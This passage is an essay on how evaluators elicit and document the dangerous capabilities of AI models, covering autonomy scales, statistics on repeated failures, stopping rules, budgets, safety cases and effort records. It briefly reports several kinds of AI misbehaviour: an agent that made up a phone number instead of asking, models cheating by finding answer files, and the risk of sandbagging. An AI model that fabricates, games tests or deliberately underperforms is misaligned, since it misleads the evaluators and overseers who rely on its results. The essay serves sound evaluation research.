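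*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* uses three levels of autonomy: primarily human, collaborative, and essentially autonomous. It rates mathematical significance separately, so that a trivial result doesn't look important because a machine found it alone. It uses so few levels to leave less room for subjective disputes. Some judgement is still needed, and the paper classes one set of results as essentially autonomous even though people corrected minor inaccuracies.

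*Depth and Autonomy* (Sanaei and Rajabzadeh, 2025), an early draft about how social scientists use language models to analyse texts, uses separate scales for different kinds of involvement. Three of these scales would suit elicitation fairly well.

| Score | Scaffolding: how far people broke down the task | Supervision of the model's work | Iteration between person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all; the model plans everything | None until a review at the end | A single pass |
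| 1 | A broad objective; the model plans most steps | Occasional spot checks | Minor changes to the prompt, then another run |
| 2 | An outline that leaves some freedom | Regular checkpoints, with possible edits | Several rounds of refinement |
| 3 | Detailed step-by-step instructions | Approval at every step | Continuous back-and-forth |

Sanaei and Rajabzadeh convert the scores to a common range and average them into one index of autonomy. Doing this for elicitation would lose much of the benefit of scoring the scales separately. A run that scores 3 for scaffolding and 0 on the other two scales has the same average as one that scores 3 for supervision and 0 on the others. Yet the first run was unaided, because people wrote detailed instructions and then left the model alone, while the second was guided, because a person approved every step of the model's own plan. The iteration scale has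 a similar problem even on its own, because its low end describes tuning between runs and its high end describes help during them.

The scales also measure how often people were involved, not how much they contributed. The GTG-1002 operators approved each major stage, which would probably score 2 out of 3 for supervision and suggest heavy human involvement. Saying that the AI did "80 to 90%" of the work suggests very little human involvement, though both descriptions could be accurate.

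Graders may also find the scales hard to apply. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh had two language models score 56 published articles with their questionnaire, and both models made errors of degree on graded items. Human graders might do better, but Sanaei and Rajabzadeh didn't test this. It seems safer to keep the two basic labels and use the supervision scale only to describe guided runs.

Kapoor and colleagues instead list each intervention and give the reason for it. They warn that without such a record, the headline result can overstate the agent's autonomy. Their app-publishing agent needed five interventions. Four were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the software that ran the agent, and they didn't count these against the agent. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it already had. They acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure failure was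 a judgement call. A stricter evaluator might have counted it as a second failure by the agent, and readers can do the same because the paper explains each case.

A list like this is more informative than a grade, but counting interventions can affect how a model behaves. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. At the phone number field in Apple's form, the agent made up a number instead of asking for a real one, and the researchers think the instruction may have encouraged this. The invented number didn't appear in the count of interventions, and they found it only by reading the logs.

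## How much effort is enough, and what does a failure then show?

A success in a capability evaluation is more conclusive than a failure. If a model completes a task without anyone supplying part of the solution, people who can match the evaluator's effort and access can get the same capability from it. If the model fails, the evaluator knows only that this much effort was not enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound. Safeguards must cover at least those capabilities, and nobody can be certain how much further they need to go. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a commonplace of AI evaluation and says a claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as "the effort spent asking".

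Failures are still evidence, and a developer relies on them whenever it releases a model on the grounds that the model lacks a dangerous capability. The strength of that evidence depends on how many times the model tried and how good its set-up was. Statistics can account for the number of attempts, but not for the quality of the set-up.

### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose a model makes 60 independent attempts at a task with the same prompt, tools and token limit, and every attempt fails. If its true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. After n failures, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits the formal version of this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

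A bound of 5% may not be low enough. Sixty failures can't rule out a success rate of 1%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It takes about 300 failures to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

The same paper defines an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk when the number of attempts is limited. As an invented example, suppose a success rate of 0.1% is acceptable and 5% is not. Sixty failures in sixty attempts are about 20 times as likely at the acceptable rate as at the unacceptable one, so they are strong evidence that the risk is acceptable. If the unacceptable rate is 1% instead, they are only 1.7 times as likely, so the evaluator learns very little.

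Evaluators who stop early to save money are most likely to go wrong when successes are rare. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a program that stops sampling once its estimate of the success rate is precise enough. If that estimate is below 1%, the program by default treats its uncertainty interval as five times wider than it is. With no successes, doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the interval, so the program needs about five times as many attempts to stop as it would without this adjustment.

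METR's example evaluation protocol has a stricter rule for a developer whose safety argument depends on a score being below some threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer must either keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold, or treat the model as above it. The interval must be corrected for repeated checking, because a developer who can stop at any time will eventually get a favourable result by chance.

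A bound on a model's success rate with one prompt doesn't cover a better prompt. In the customer-orders example, the model answered a one-line request by describing the program instead of writing it. It might have done so 60 times in a row, and the evaluator could have concluded, correctly, that this request works less than 5% of the time. With an interpreter and a fuller prompt, the same model succeeded on its third program. The two results are consistent because the 60 attempts would have tested only the first set-up. To extend the bound to other set-ups, the evaluator would need a random sample of the prompts and scaffolds that threat actors might use, and nobody knows how to draw one.

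### Stopping when the easy improvements run out

To rule out better set-ups, an evaluator therefore needs to argue that the search was thorough enough that any easy improvement would probably have turned up. METR's elicitation guidelines set out a procedure intended to support that argument. Evaluators start with at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and with the best scaffold available. They then carry out rounds of elicitation on the development tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have addressed every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can address just the five most important causes of these other failures. After the test runs, they make a declaration about the result.

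The limit of five causes keeps the work finite. Without it, a long task could keep producing new kinds of failure, because fixing one problem often lets a model get far enough to meet the next. But the rule doesn't account for how fast the score is rising. If fixing the fourth and fifth causes each added eight points to the development score, fixing a sixth might well help too, yet the rule would let the evaluators stop.

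The declaration partly makes up for this. The evaluators attest that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance, which METR takes to mean that another team probably couldn't beat their test score by much. They also attest that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, METR would check both claims afterwards by asking another team to try to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what later agents achieve.

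Without such a check, the declaration is weak evidence, because a team that has tried very little can sincerely say it knows of no easy improvement. Evaluators can detect some signs of poor elicitation without a second team. METR suggests that low scores on relatively easy tasks may be one such sign, and that evaluators should try their whole procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is about what they expect.

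METR hoped that a small team could do this amount of elicitation within a month, once it was set up and experienced in such evaluations. METR chose this figure as a compromise between cost and the risk of a massive underestimate, rather than deriving it from an experiment. If a developer's team can't get much more out of a model over a month, METR considers that "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. METR cautions that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, and that general progress in building agents may later make a difficult improvement easy.

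Using more than one team reduces the chance of missing an existing technique through bad luck. Suppose any competent team has a 30% chance of finding a simple trick within a month. One team will miss it 70% of the time, but three independent teams will all miss it only 34% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the teams have read the same papers and start from the same scaffold. More teams don't guard against later progress, which may depend on techniques that don't exist yet.

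Petrov and Volkov propose paying outsiders to do this through "elicitation bounties". In their two hacking contests, AI agents finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams and the top 10% of about 8,000, for a total of $7,500 in prizes. That is far less than the budget of up to $2 million that METR considers reasonable for an evaluation. The prize money doesn't reflect the total effort, though, since one entrant had already put 500 hours into its agent. Open contests are also unsuitable for tasks that would reveal hazardous information, including much of the work on biological weapons.

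### Matching the threat actor

An evaluator can ask what a particular group could get from a model, rather than the most that anyone could. Redwood Research's human-bounding elicitation does this by having a red team play the adversary. If the red team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for and still can't get dangerous performance from the model, those people probably can't either, though other people might get more from it.

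The comparison is fairly simple as long as the model and the conditions of its use stay the same. Lone terrorists can use any scaffold or fine-tuning method that the open-source community publishes, but so can the red team, which therefore keeps its advantage. When methods improve, the developer has to repeat the evaluation. Repeating it is enough in principle if the model runs only on secure servers, because the developer can restrict access when a new result is alarming.

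The argument is much weaker once the weights are public. If a new evaluation then revealed a danger, the developer couldn't recall the copies, so it would have to anticipate before release everything that people would later learn to do with the model. Few of the researchers who improve open models are malicious, but a terrorist with little skill can download the tools they publish. Even a red team more capable than any terrorist at the time of release may therefore underestimate what terrorists can do with the model months later.

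Google DeepMind also compares elicitation effort with the threat actor's, but doesn't think evaluators need to exceed it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score a model would probably reach with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". A cautious developer could put in more quality-adjusted effort than that, but the paper considers this likely too conservative and a poor use of effort. It says there is always some way to improve a score, so the amount of elicitation appropriate for a dangerous capability evaluation "remains an open question".

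An evaluator that only matches the threat actor can still underestimate what attackers will achieve. If an evaluator and an attacker are equally able and work independently, the attacker has an even chance of finding the better set-up. With ten such attackers, the chance that at least one beats the evaluator is 10 in 11, or 91%. This doesn't make the evaluation useless, since the best attacker may be ahead by only a point or two. But a developer that chooses to match its adversaries should take their number into account and expect some of them to exceed its score.

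The approach also requires describing the adversary specifically enough to compare with the evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer's policy 75% on this criterion and asked for more detail about the resources the policy assumes threat actors have. "A motivated bad actor" could mean one person working for a weekend or a criminal group that employs programmers.

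### Fixed budgets

An evaluator can avoid arguments about when to stop by setting a limit before the runs begin. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in FrontierMath Erdős, a harmless benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt at each, which ends when it succeeds, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours.

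*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models under this rule. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra then had further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different agent set-up. Across all its attempts, it solved five conjectures.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Result under the $300 rule |
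|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Solved |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Solved |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | Not solved |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | Not solved |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | Not solved |

The 3% score is correct under the rule, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model couldn't solve the other 66. Problem 1 shows how arbitrary the limit can be. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Each attempt could therefore spend well over $500 at the real prices. The model disproved the conjecture for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded that result from the score because it had cost more than $300. The model's budget tool had also overstated how much money was left, so the model might have behaved differently under the real limit.

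The larger budgets brought diminishing returns. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, so eleven times the money produced two and a half times as many solutions. But the failures don't show that the model can't solve the remaining problems. GPT-6 Astra made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of them, or about three per problem, and three failures rule out only success rates above 63%. If the model could solve a problem one time in three, as it did with problems 548 and 571, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

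A model may also fail because it runs out of budget while writing a correct argument in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an extreme case, an earlier AI result whose ordinary proof took 18 pages and whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The announcement therefore limits its conclusion to what GPT-6 Astra achieved "in this scaffold, at this budget", and a fixed-budget result can support little more than that.

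By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs earlier that month. OpenAI's proofs are weak evidence about whether Epoch AI under-elicited GPT-6 Astra, because they came from a different model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI used an unreleased model and posed about 4,000 problems to it.

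Almost any reasonable budget will do for comparing models if it is the same for all of them, but a budget for judging danger should reflect what a threat actor would spend. METR's protocol sets it at no less than twice the cost of the human labour the task would need, so an attack that takes an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour would get a budget of at least $4,000. METR accepted that a model which succeeded only at a much higher price could still be concerning. It kept the limit partly because agents at the time generally made poor use of much more computation. That reason has weakened since 2024, because UK AISI found that some recent models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

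### Elicitation as a premise in a safety case

The amount of elicitation matters most when a developer uses a model's failures to justify releasing it. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how such an argument could work for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. They use an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even with no safeguards.

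The argument moves from a broad claim to specific test results, starting with a threat scenario such as a person without technical expertise using the model to attack critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, in this case hacking exercises that involve finding and exploiting security flaws, and sets a threshold by estimating how well people at different skill levels would do on them. If the model can't lift the non-expert to the next level up, a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer concludes that this scenario poses no unacceptable risk.

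That conclusion also assumes that the evaluators drew out as much of the model's capability as the scenario requires. If they did not, the argument fails even if every reported score is accurate. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. The evaluators may not have been rigorous enough, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming for strategic reasons.

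The rigour needed depends on the scenario. Limited elicitation may be adequate for unsophisticated attackers, but more capable attackers call for more thorough elicitation. At the most rigorous level, evaluators keep refining prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until no spurious failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they continue as long as they know of any approach that would predictably give a large improvement.

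The condition about diminishing returns corrects the weakness in METR's limit of five causes, because a team could not stop while its score was still rising quickly. A flat score may still mean only that the team has exhausted one line of work. If a model keeps failing because it can't read a certain type of file, a hundred new prompts may not help, but a new tool could.

Goemans and colleagues list evidence that a developer could offer for the premise, along with "defeaters", which are ways the evidence could fail to support it.

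| Evidence that elicitation was adequate | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Evaluators follow leaderboards and developer forums to keep up with the best techniques | Some people who find improvements have reasons to keep them secret |
| Evaluators fine-tune the model on examples of successful work | A state may have better private data, such as a collection of unpublished security flaws |
| The model still performs poorly after fine-tuning, which suggests it isn't sandbagging | The examples may suit the model badly, or the training may not carry over to new tasks |
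| Capabilities have grown steadily across a family of models, which makes a sudden ability to evade fine-tuning unlikely | Capabilities may jump abruptly |

The template also assumes, without evidence, that lack of rigour and sandbagging are the only important sources of under-elicitation. It calls for independent review of the elicitation report and the transcripts, which should catch careless work. But reviewers can't see results from techniques that nobody tried, so they have to rely on their own knowledge of what might have worked.

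Goemans and colleagues thought that models in 2024 were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. If future models are able and willing to sandbag, a developer could not rely on elicitation effort alone. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that there is no agreement on what measures would then be sufficient.

### Leaving a margin

The template protects against secret techniques and private data mainly by setting a conservative threshold. Suppose experts believe that a model becomes dangerous when it can score 60% on a set of tasks. If the developer acts at 40%, a model that scores just under 40% won't trigger a response, but people would still have to raise its score by about 20 points to make it dangerous.

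It is hard to know how large the margin should be. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 added 26 points in METR's tests, and Google's changes to an agent raised one cybersecurity score from 5% to 100%. A margin of 20 points would have been too small in either case. Those gains started from fairly basic set-ups, though, and a team that has already spent a month on elicitation can reasonably expect smaller further gains. The margin should therefore depend on how much work the evaluators did, and a developer that spends less on elicitation should accept a lower threshold.

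Developers also use margins to allow for the time between evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says they usually measure these margins in months or in "effective compute", training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Elicitation can use up these margins too. In the older results that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, most techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. One such technique, discovered after the evaluation, could by itself exceed a fourfold margin in effective compute.

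In 2024, METR offered a "very conservative" bound for models that might act autonomously. If a model's time horizon was below one hour under METR's protocol, METR thought it unlikely that deploying the model, or even building a successor with up to four times the effective compute, would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. In 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours, counting cheating as failure. METR calculated the two figures differently and didn't consider the later one robust, but the model appears to be far outside the range the bound covered. A developer would therefore need a different argument that the model is safe, though the estimate doesn't show that it is dangerous.

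### The cost of another month

More elicitation would reduce the risk of missing a dangerous capability, but it takes money and specialist time and often delays the release. METR calculates that ten evaluations a year at $2 million each would cost a developer $20 million, and thinks that much more than this might start to be a significant expense for the smallest companies building frontier models. Elicitation also produces prompts and scaffolds that would help an attacker if they leaked.

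Suppose another month of elicitation costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of revealing a capability that would change the decision to release. The month is worth paying for if avoiding a mistaken release is worth more than $40 million, which seems likely when the release could lead to a major catastrophe. The case for each further month weakens as the easy improvements run out and the chance of a discovery falls. The developer might also reduce risk more by spending the same money on safeguards or more realistic tasks. Similarly, METR thinks that narrowing the confidence interval adds little, because most of the uncertainty is usually about whether the threshold is in the right place.

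If the score is above the threshold at which the developer would act, further elicitation can't change that decision and the evaluators can stop. They can also stop if the developer intends to apply its strongest safeguards whatever the result. Extra effort is most valuable when the score is below the threshold but close enough for a plausible improvement to raise it above.

Too much elicitation can also cause false alarms. Evaluators may reach a score that no realistic attacker could match, and the developer may then restrict a useful model unnecessarily. METR suggests that when a model crosses a conservative threshold, the developer should often pause and build a more thorough evaluation before paying for expensive safeguards. A developer under commercial pressure may design the new evaluation to give the result it wants, so METR also asks for independent experts to examine it.

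How much effort is enough also depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision to release the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can stop testing after a month, release the model, and test it again when someone publishes a better scaffold. If the company plans to publish the weights, it won't be able to act on a later result, so it has good reason to pay for a second month of testing and a second team before the release.

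## What should an evaluator record?

Readers can't tell how much a model's failure means unless they know how hard the evaluators tried. Several organisations have published standards or guides on what to document, but these cover prompts, settings and computation in much more detail than the people who did the work.

### STREAM's elicitation criteria

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, is the most specific of these. It has 28 criteria, three of which concern elicitation. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting the criterion in full.

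| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had all its safeguards or fewer | An estimate of the difference in capability, if the developer didn't test the released version |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each evaluation, and whether testers tried to bypass them | How rigorous those attempts were, "e.g. in time spent", or why nobody made any. Where relevant, how much refusals affected the results |
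| Elicitation methods | How the evaluators prompted the model and sampled its answers, which tools and scaffold they gave it, and any fine-tuning | A detailed account that includes the fine-tuning data, the prompt design process, limits on tokens or running time, and sampling settings such as temperature |

These criteria mention human time only once, as an example of how a developer might show that its attempts to bypass safeguards were rigorous. The general criterion on elicitation methods covers resource limits on the model, but not how many people worked on elicitation, for how long, or how many versions they tried.

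Hours are more prominent in the example texts that accompany the criteria. The text on safeguards reports 240 person-hours of work by an internal red team, plus 12 hours on an evaluation where the model often refused. The text on elicitation methods describes six researchers working for eight weeks. But McCaslin and colleagues say these texts are exemplary and a report can often meet the standard with less. A developer that spent two days on elicitation could therefore get the same grade as one that spent two months, if it described its methods equally well.

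This is partly deliberate, because STREAM grades the reporting and not the evaluation. A clear account of poor elicitation can earn full marks, and readers are supposed to notice that the elicitation was poor. That would be easier if the report gave the hours spent on elicitation, which take only a few sentences to state in the model texts.

Even the example text leaves out some details that affect the score. The imaginary team refines its elicitation on a representative subset of the questions, but the text doesn't specify whether those questions also count towards the final score. The team also generates five answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest mark, and retries low-scoring questions up to three more times. A user without the marking scheme couldn't choose answers this way.

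Under a separate STREAM criterion, developers should report results under different testing conditions or state that they didn't try any. In the example, the model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also has a larger resource limit and is scored on the best of five answers. The last step changes two things, so readers can't tell which produced the extra 11 points. The example also has no score from before the team began its elicitation work, so it doesn't show how much that work raised the score.

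### Recording each change

The International Network asks for something closer to a laboratory notebook. Whenever evaluators change a prompt or another part of the protocol, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also keep a record of the settings they discarded and explain their final choice. For a set of 20 programming tasks similar to the customer-orders example, part of such a log might look like this, with invented figures:

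| Change | Reason | Development score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model an interpreter | Programs crashed and the model couldn't see the errors | 20% to 45% | Kept |
| Told the model to write its own tests first | It made arithmetic errors without noticing | 45% to 40%, with several runs hitting the token limit | Discarded |
| Specified the output format | Correct programs failed because of added commentary | 45% to 55% | Kept |

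The discarded change may be the most useful entry for another evaluator. The 5-point drop is just one task, and the token limit caused it, so the same instruction might help with a higher limit. Other evaluators would have no reason to try that instruction if the report described only the final set-up.

The Network also wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model's work and any automatic grader's. With the logs, they should record the model version, the exact version of the evaluation code, the settings, and the company that served the model, since the same model's capabilities can differ materially between providers. They should also label each log with the run's purpose, such as debugging, development or final test. Without these labels, an evaluator could present a lucky development run as the final result, and a reviewer with all the logs might not be able to tell.

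These rules apply to automated evaluations of models, and the International Network's guide excludes agentic evaluations, red-team testing and human uplift studies. Help during the run matters most in those evaluations, because an uplift study tests how a person uses the model, and a long agentic run gives people many chances to intervene. The guide has no rule for recording such help. Kapoor and colleagues set a better example with their app-publishing agent by listing each intervention and the reason for it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, proposes general disclosure principles that also extend beyond automated evaluations.

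UK AISI spent two months developing an internal checklist for elicitation experiments, which it summarises under three headings. For scientific rigour, researchers establish an appropriate baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and guard against data leakage from the test tasks into the tuning. For knowledge sharing, they use consistent formats and report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. For craftsmanship, they fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that could help.

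The baseline is the most important addition to a public report, because readers can't tell how much elicitation contributed to a final score of 34% without knowing the model's score beforehand. The instruction to exhaust prompting techniques is harder to check, since two teams could both claim to have followed it after very different amounts of work. This is another reason to record the work itself.

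In the United States, NIST released its draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guide is voluntary, and its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The International Network's own guide, published in July, still cited the initial draft. NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation", and the name for this work varies between reports.

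*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, discusses the draft's individual practices, including documenting evaluation protocol settings, tracking results, and considering whether to report item-level results alongside the averages. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also tells evaluators to qualify their claims, and the Princeton researchers want those qualifications to mention whether people will supervise the system in use. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough with a person checking its work but not without one. The same qualification would help readers of a dangerous capability evaluation, who need to know whether a score applies to an attack in which a person supervises the system.

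The Box Commons, a group interested in certifying AI agents, says in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the NIST draft also covers scaffolds, budgets in tokens, time and money, and stopping conditions for open-ended tasks. Those stopping conditions determine when an agent's run ends. Evaluators need a separate rule for when to stop improving the agent.

### Plans and assumptions

A log written during the work can't show what the evaluators originally intended. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes that evaluators pre-register their plans, as many researchers in medicine and psychology do. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, plan the project, and register the resulting plan before going further. They later document and justify any departures from it. This is meant to make selective reporting easier to detect, because readers can compare the report with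 the plan.

Elicitation fits awkwardly into such a plan, because each new prompt depends on how the last one failed and nobody can list them all in advance. Carro and colleagues allow for revision by making the protocol iterative and letting evaluators return to earlier stages. For elicitation, evaluators could register the things that shouldn't depend on what they find:

- how they will divide the tasks
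- how much time and computation they will spend, and when they will stop
- what help they will allow during runs
- how they will treat cheating, crashes and repeated runs
- which score will be the main result

The rule on cheating can greatly affect the result, as it did for METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR had a standard rule and also reported the results under alternative rules. An evaluator with no rule could have looked at all the results and then picked the one it preferred.

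The International Network also considers pre-registration best practice. Its version has evaluators review and approve both the planned experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model for testing. STREAM is less strict. It doesn't require developers to set their thresholds of concern in advance, but for full credit they must say whether they did. In either case, the plan is more convincing if someone outside the organisation holds a dated copy. Otherwise a developer could write several plans and publish the one that matched its results.

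A plan also rests on assumptions that won't appear in any log. *Declare and Justify* argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the developer has considered all the important threats, that its test tasks are valid stand-ins for the real ones, and that it has elicited the model's capabilities adequately. According to the paper, many such assumptions can't be justified well at present. It proposes that regulators halt development if an evaluation reveals unacceptable danger or the developer can't adequately justify its assumptions.

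That rule is severe because it could immediately stop a good deal of AI development if the paper is right about the current state of the evidence. Requiring evaluators to declare their assumptions is useful even without the penalty. An evaluator can write "We assume that attackers cannot fine-tune the model" in one line, and readers then know which event would make the evaluation out of date.

### An effort record, filled in

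These requirements fit into a record of about a page. The entries on the model and computation follow STREAM, and those on iterations and data splits follow the International Network's guide. The score before tuning is included because UK AISI emphasises baselines. The entries on the stopping rule and departures from the plan are based on PREP-Eval, and the entry on assumptions is based on *Declare and Justify*. The full breakdown of hours, the starting point and the help during runs go beyond the STREAM criteria and the Network's guide.

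The evaluation below is invented. A team tests a model on 80 practical hacking exercises on isolated computers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | A criminal group of five skilled programmers with a month to prepare |
| Model and access | Release version with its refusal training removed. The team could read the model's reasoning but could not fine-tune it |
| People and skills | Two engineers with three years' experience of building agents, both new to this model. One security professional helped with tuning and another guided runs |
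| Hours | Tuning: 240 from the engineers and 30 from the security professional. Guidance: 44. Reading transcripts and checking grades: 36. Total: 350 |
| Starting point | The team's existing scaffold, which took about 400 hours to build for an earlier model |
| Iterations | 14 changes, of which the team kept 7. One discarded change was a search in which a program tried 40 rewordings of the prompt. Best development score: 18% at the start, 31% after five changes, 36% after nine, 41% after fourteen |
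| Data splits | 5 exploratory exercises, 45 for development, 30 for the test. Nobody involved in tuning saw the test exercises beforehand |
| Computation | Development: up to 5 million tokens per run, $15,000 in all. Scored runs: up to 20 million tokens each, $6,000 in all. After tuning, 22 of the 99 failed unaided runs hit the limit |
| Help during runs | Unaided runs: none. Guided runs: 96 messages, made up of 52 corrections, 31 hints and 13 approvals |
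| Exclusions and repeats | The team repeated 4 runs after a computer crashed. It counted 3 tuned, unaided runs as failures because the model had found a file of answers |
| Stopping rule | Set in advance: stop after 240 engineer-hours, or sooner if five changes in a row add less than 3 points to the best development score. The hours ran out first |
| Departures from plan | Five unaided attempts per test exercise instead of ten, to save money |
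| Test scores | Unaided, before tuning: 24 of 150 runs (16%). Unaided, after tuning: 51 of 150 (34%). Guided, after tuning: 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Assumptions | The exercises resemble real targets, attackers can't fine-tune the model, and the model didn't underperform deliberately. The team did not test the last of these |

The record gives readers several reasons not to take the 34% for the model's limit, which they could easily do if the report gave only the score. The threat actor has five people for a month, or about 800 hours at 40 hours a week. The team spent 270 hours on tuning, and adding the 400 hours behind its existing scaffold brings the total to only 670. The team also ran out of time while it was still finding improvements, since the best development score had risen by 5 points over the last five changes.

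Readers can also work out how much some of the team's decisions matter. Counting the three runs with the answer file as successes would have made the score 36%, so that decision makes little difference. The token limit could matter much more, because the score would have been 49% if all 22 runs that hit it would otherwise have succeeded. That is an extreme assumption, but the possible increase is large enough that a higher limit should be the next thing to try.

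After tuning, the score was 18 points higher on exercises the team hadn't used for tuning and 23 points higher on the development exercises. Some of that difference may come from the selection effect, since the team had tried 54 set-ups, counting the 40 rewordings. The entry "14 changes" would have left out most of those set-ups.

The guided score is 23 points higher than the unaided one, and the record includes the effort this took. The security professional spent about an hour and a half on each exercise and sent about three messages. More than half of the messages were corrections, which suggests that the model often made mistakes that a professional could spot. The team would need to publish or share the messages themselves before anyone could judge whether they gave away part of the solution.

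### Skill, secrecy and cost

The hours in this record don't measure skill. An expert may achieve more in an afternoon than a beginner does in a month, and in Palisade's first hacking contest, an entrant who had spent 17 hours tied with a team that had spent 500. Hours also don't measure the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation, which UK AISI treats as evolving norms rather than fixed rules.

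If a team spent only six hours on elicitation, readers have good reason to doubt its claim that a model lacks some capability, but even six hundred hours only weakly supports that claim, because the team may have spent them badly. The record therefore also gives the team's experience, its starting point and the rise in the development score. METR suggests that evaluators try their procedure on a familiar model, which tests their skill more directly, and the result could go in the record too.

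A greater danger is that hours could become a target. If a regulator required 500 hours of elicitation, a developer could meet the requirement by using inexperienced staff or counting time spent waiting for runs to finish. Disclosing the hours creates less of this incentive than a quota, though some developers might still inflate the figure to look thorough. Separate totals for tuning, guidance and review make inflation harder, as does a log of the team's work.

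A more serious concern is that publishing the record could help attackers. A prompt or scaffold that doubles a model's success rate at hacking would be useful to them, and a full log would also show them which approaches to avoid. However, most entries in the record don't describe a method, so an attacker would learn little from the number of hours, the division of the tasks or the stopping rule. The log of changes is more sensitive, since an attacker would learn where to start even from a general remark that one type of tool brought most of the improvement.

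STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details from the public without losing credit. The developer must confirm in its report that it gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party must provide a statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this specifically when only sensitive details could show how rigorous the elicitation was. Developers can do the same for proprietary methods. They can also publish a test question with the dangerous parts removed, as long as it still shows how difficult the task is.

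The value of third-party review depends on what the reviewers do with the material. A statement that an institute "received the elicitation log" shows only that the log exists. A better statement would include who read the log, how long they spent, whether they ran anything themselves, and whether they thought the elicitation adequate for the threat in question. It should also include any payment from the developer. The public still has to trust the reviewers, but that is better than trusting only the company that wants to release the model.

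Keeping records also takes time that the team could spend on elicitation. In the invented evaluation, ten minutes of notes on each of the 14 changes would take a little over two hours, and filling in the record might take a day, for a total of about 10 hours, or 3% of the 350 hours. Much of the remaining record-keeping is automatic, since evaluation frameworks such as Inspect save the model's inputs and outputs. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM not to require significantly more effort than a rigorous evaluation already involves. When they wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They also suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best, so that the developer doesn't have to reconstruct them.

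Good notes can also save time. A team that logs its work on this year's model has a list of things to try on next year's and doesn't have to repeat failed experiments. These savings mostly go to organisations that test many models. An outside evaluator with one week of access has to spend part of that week taking notes and may never test a similar model again.

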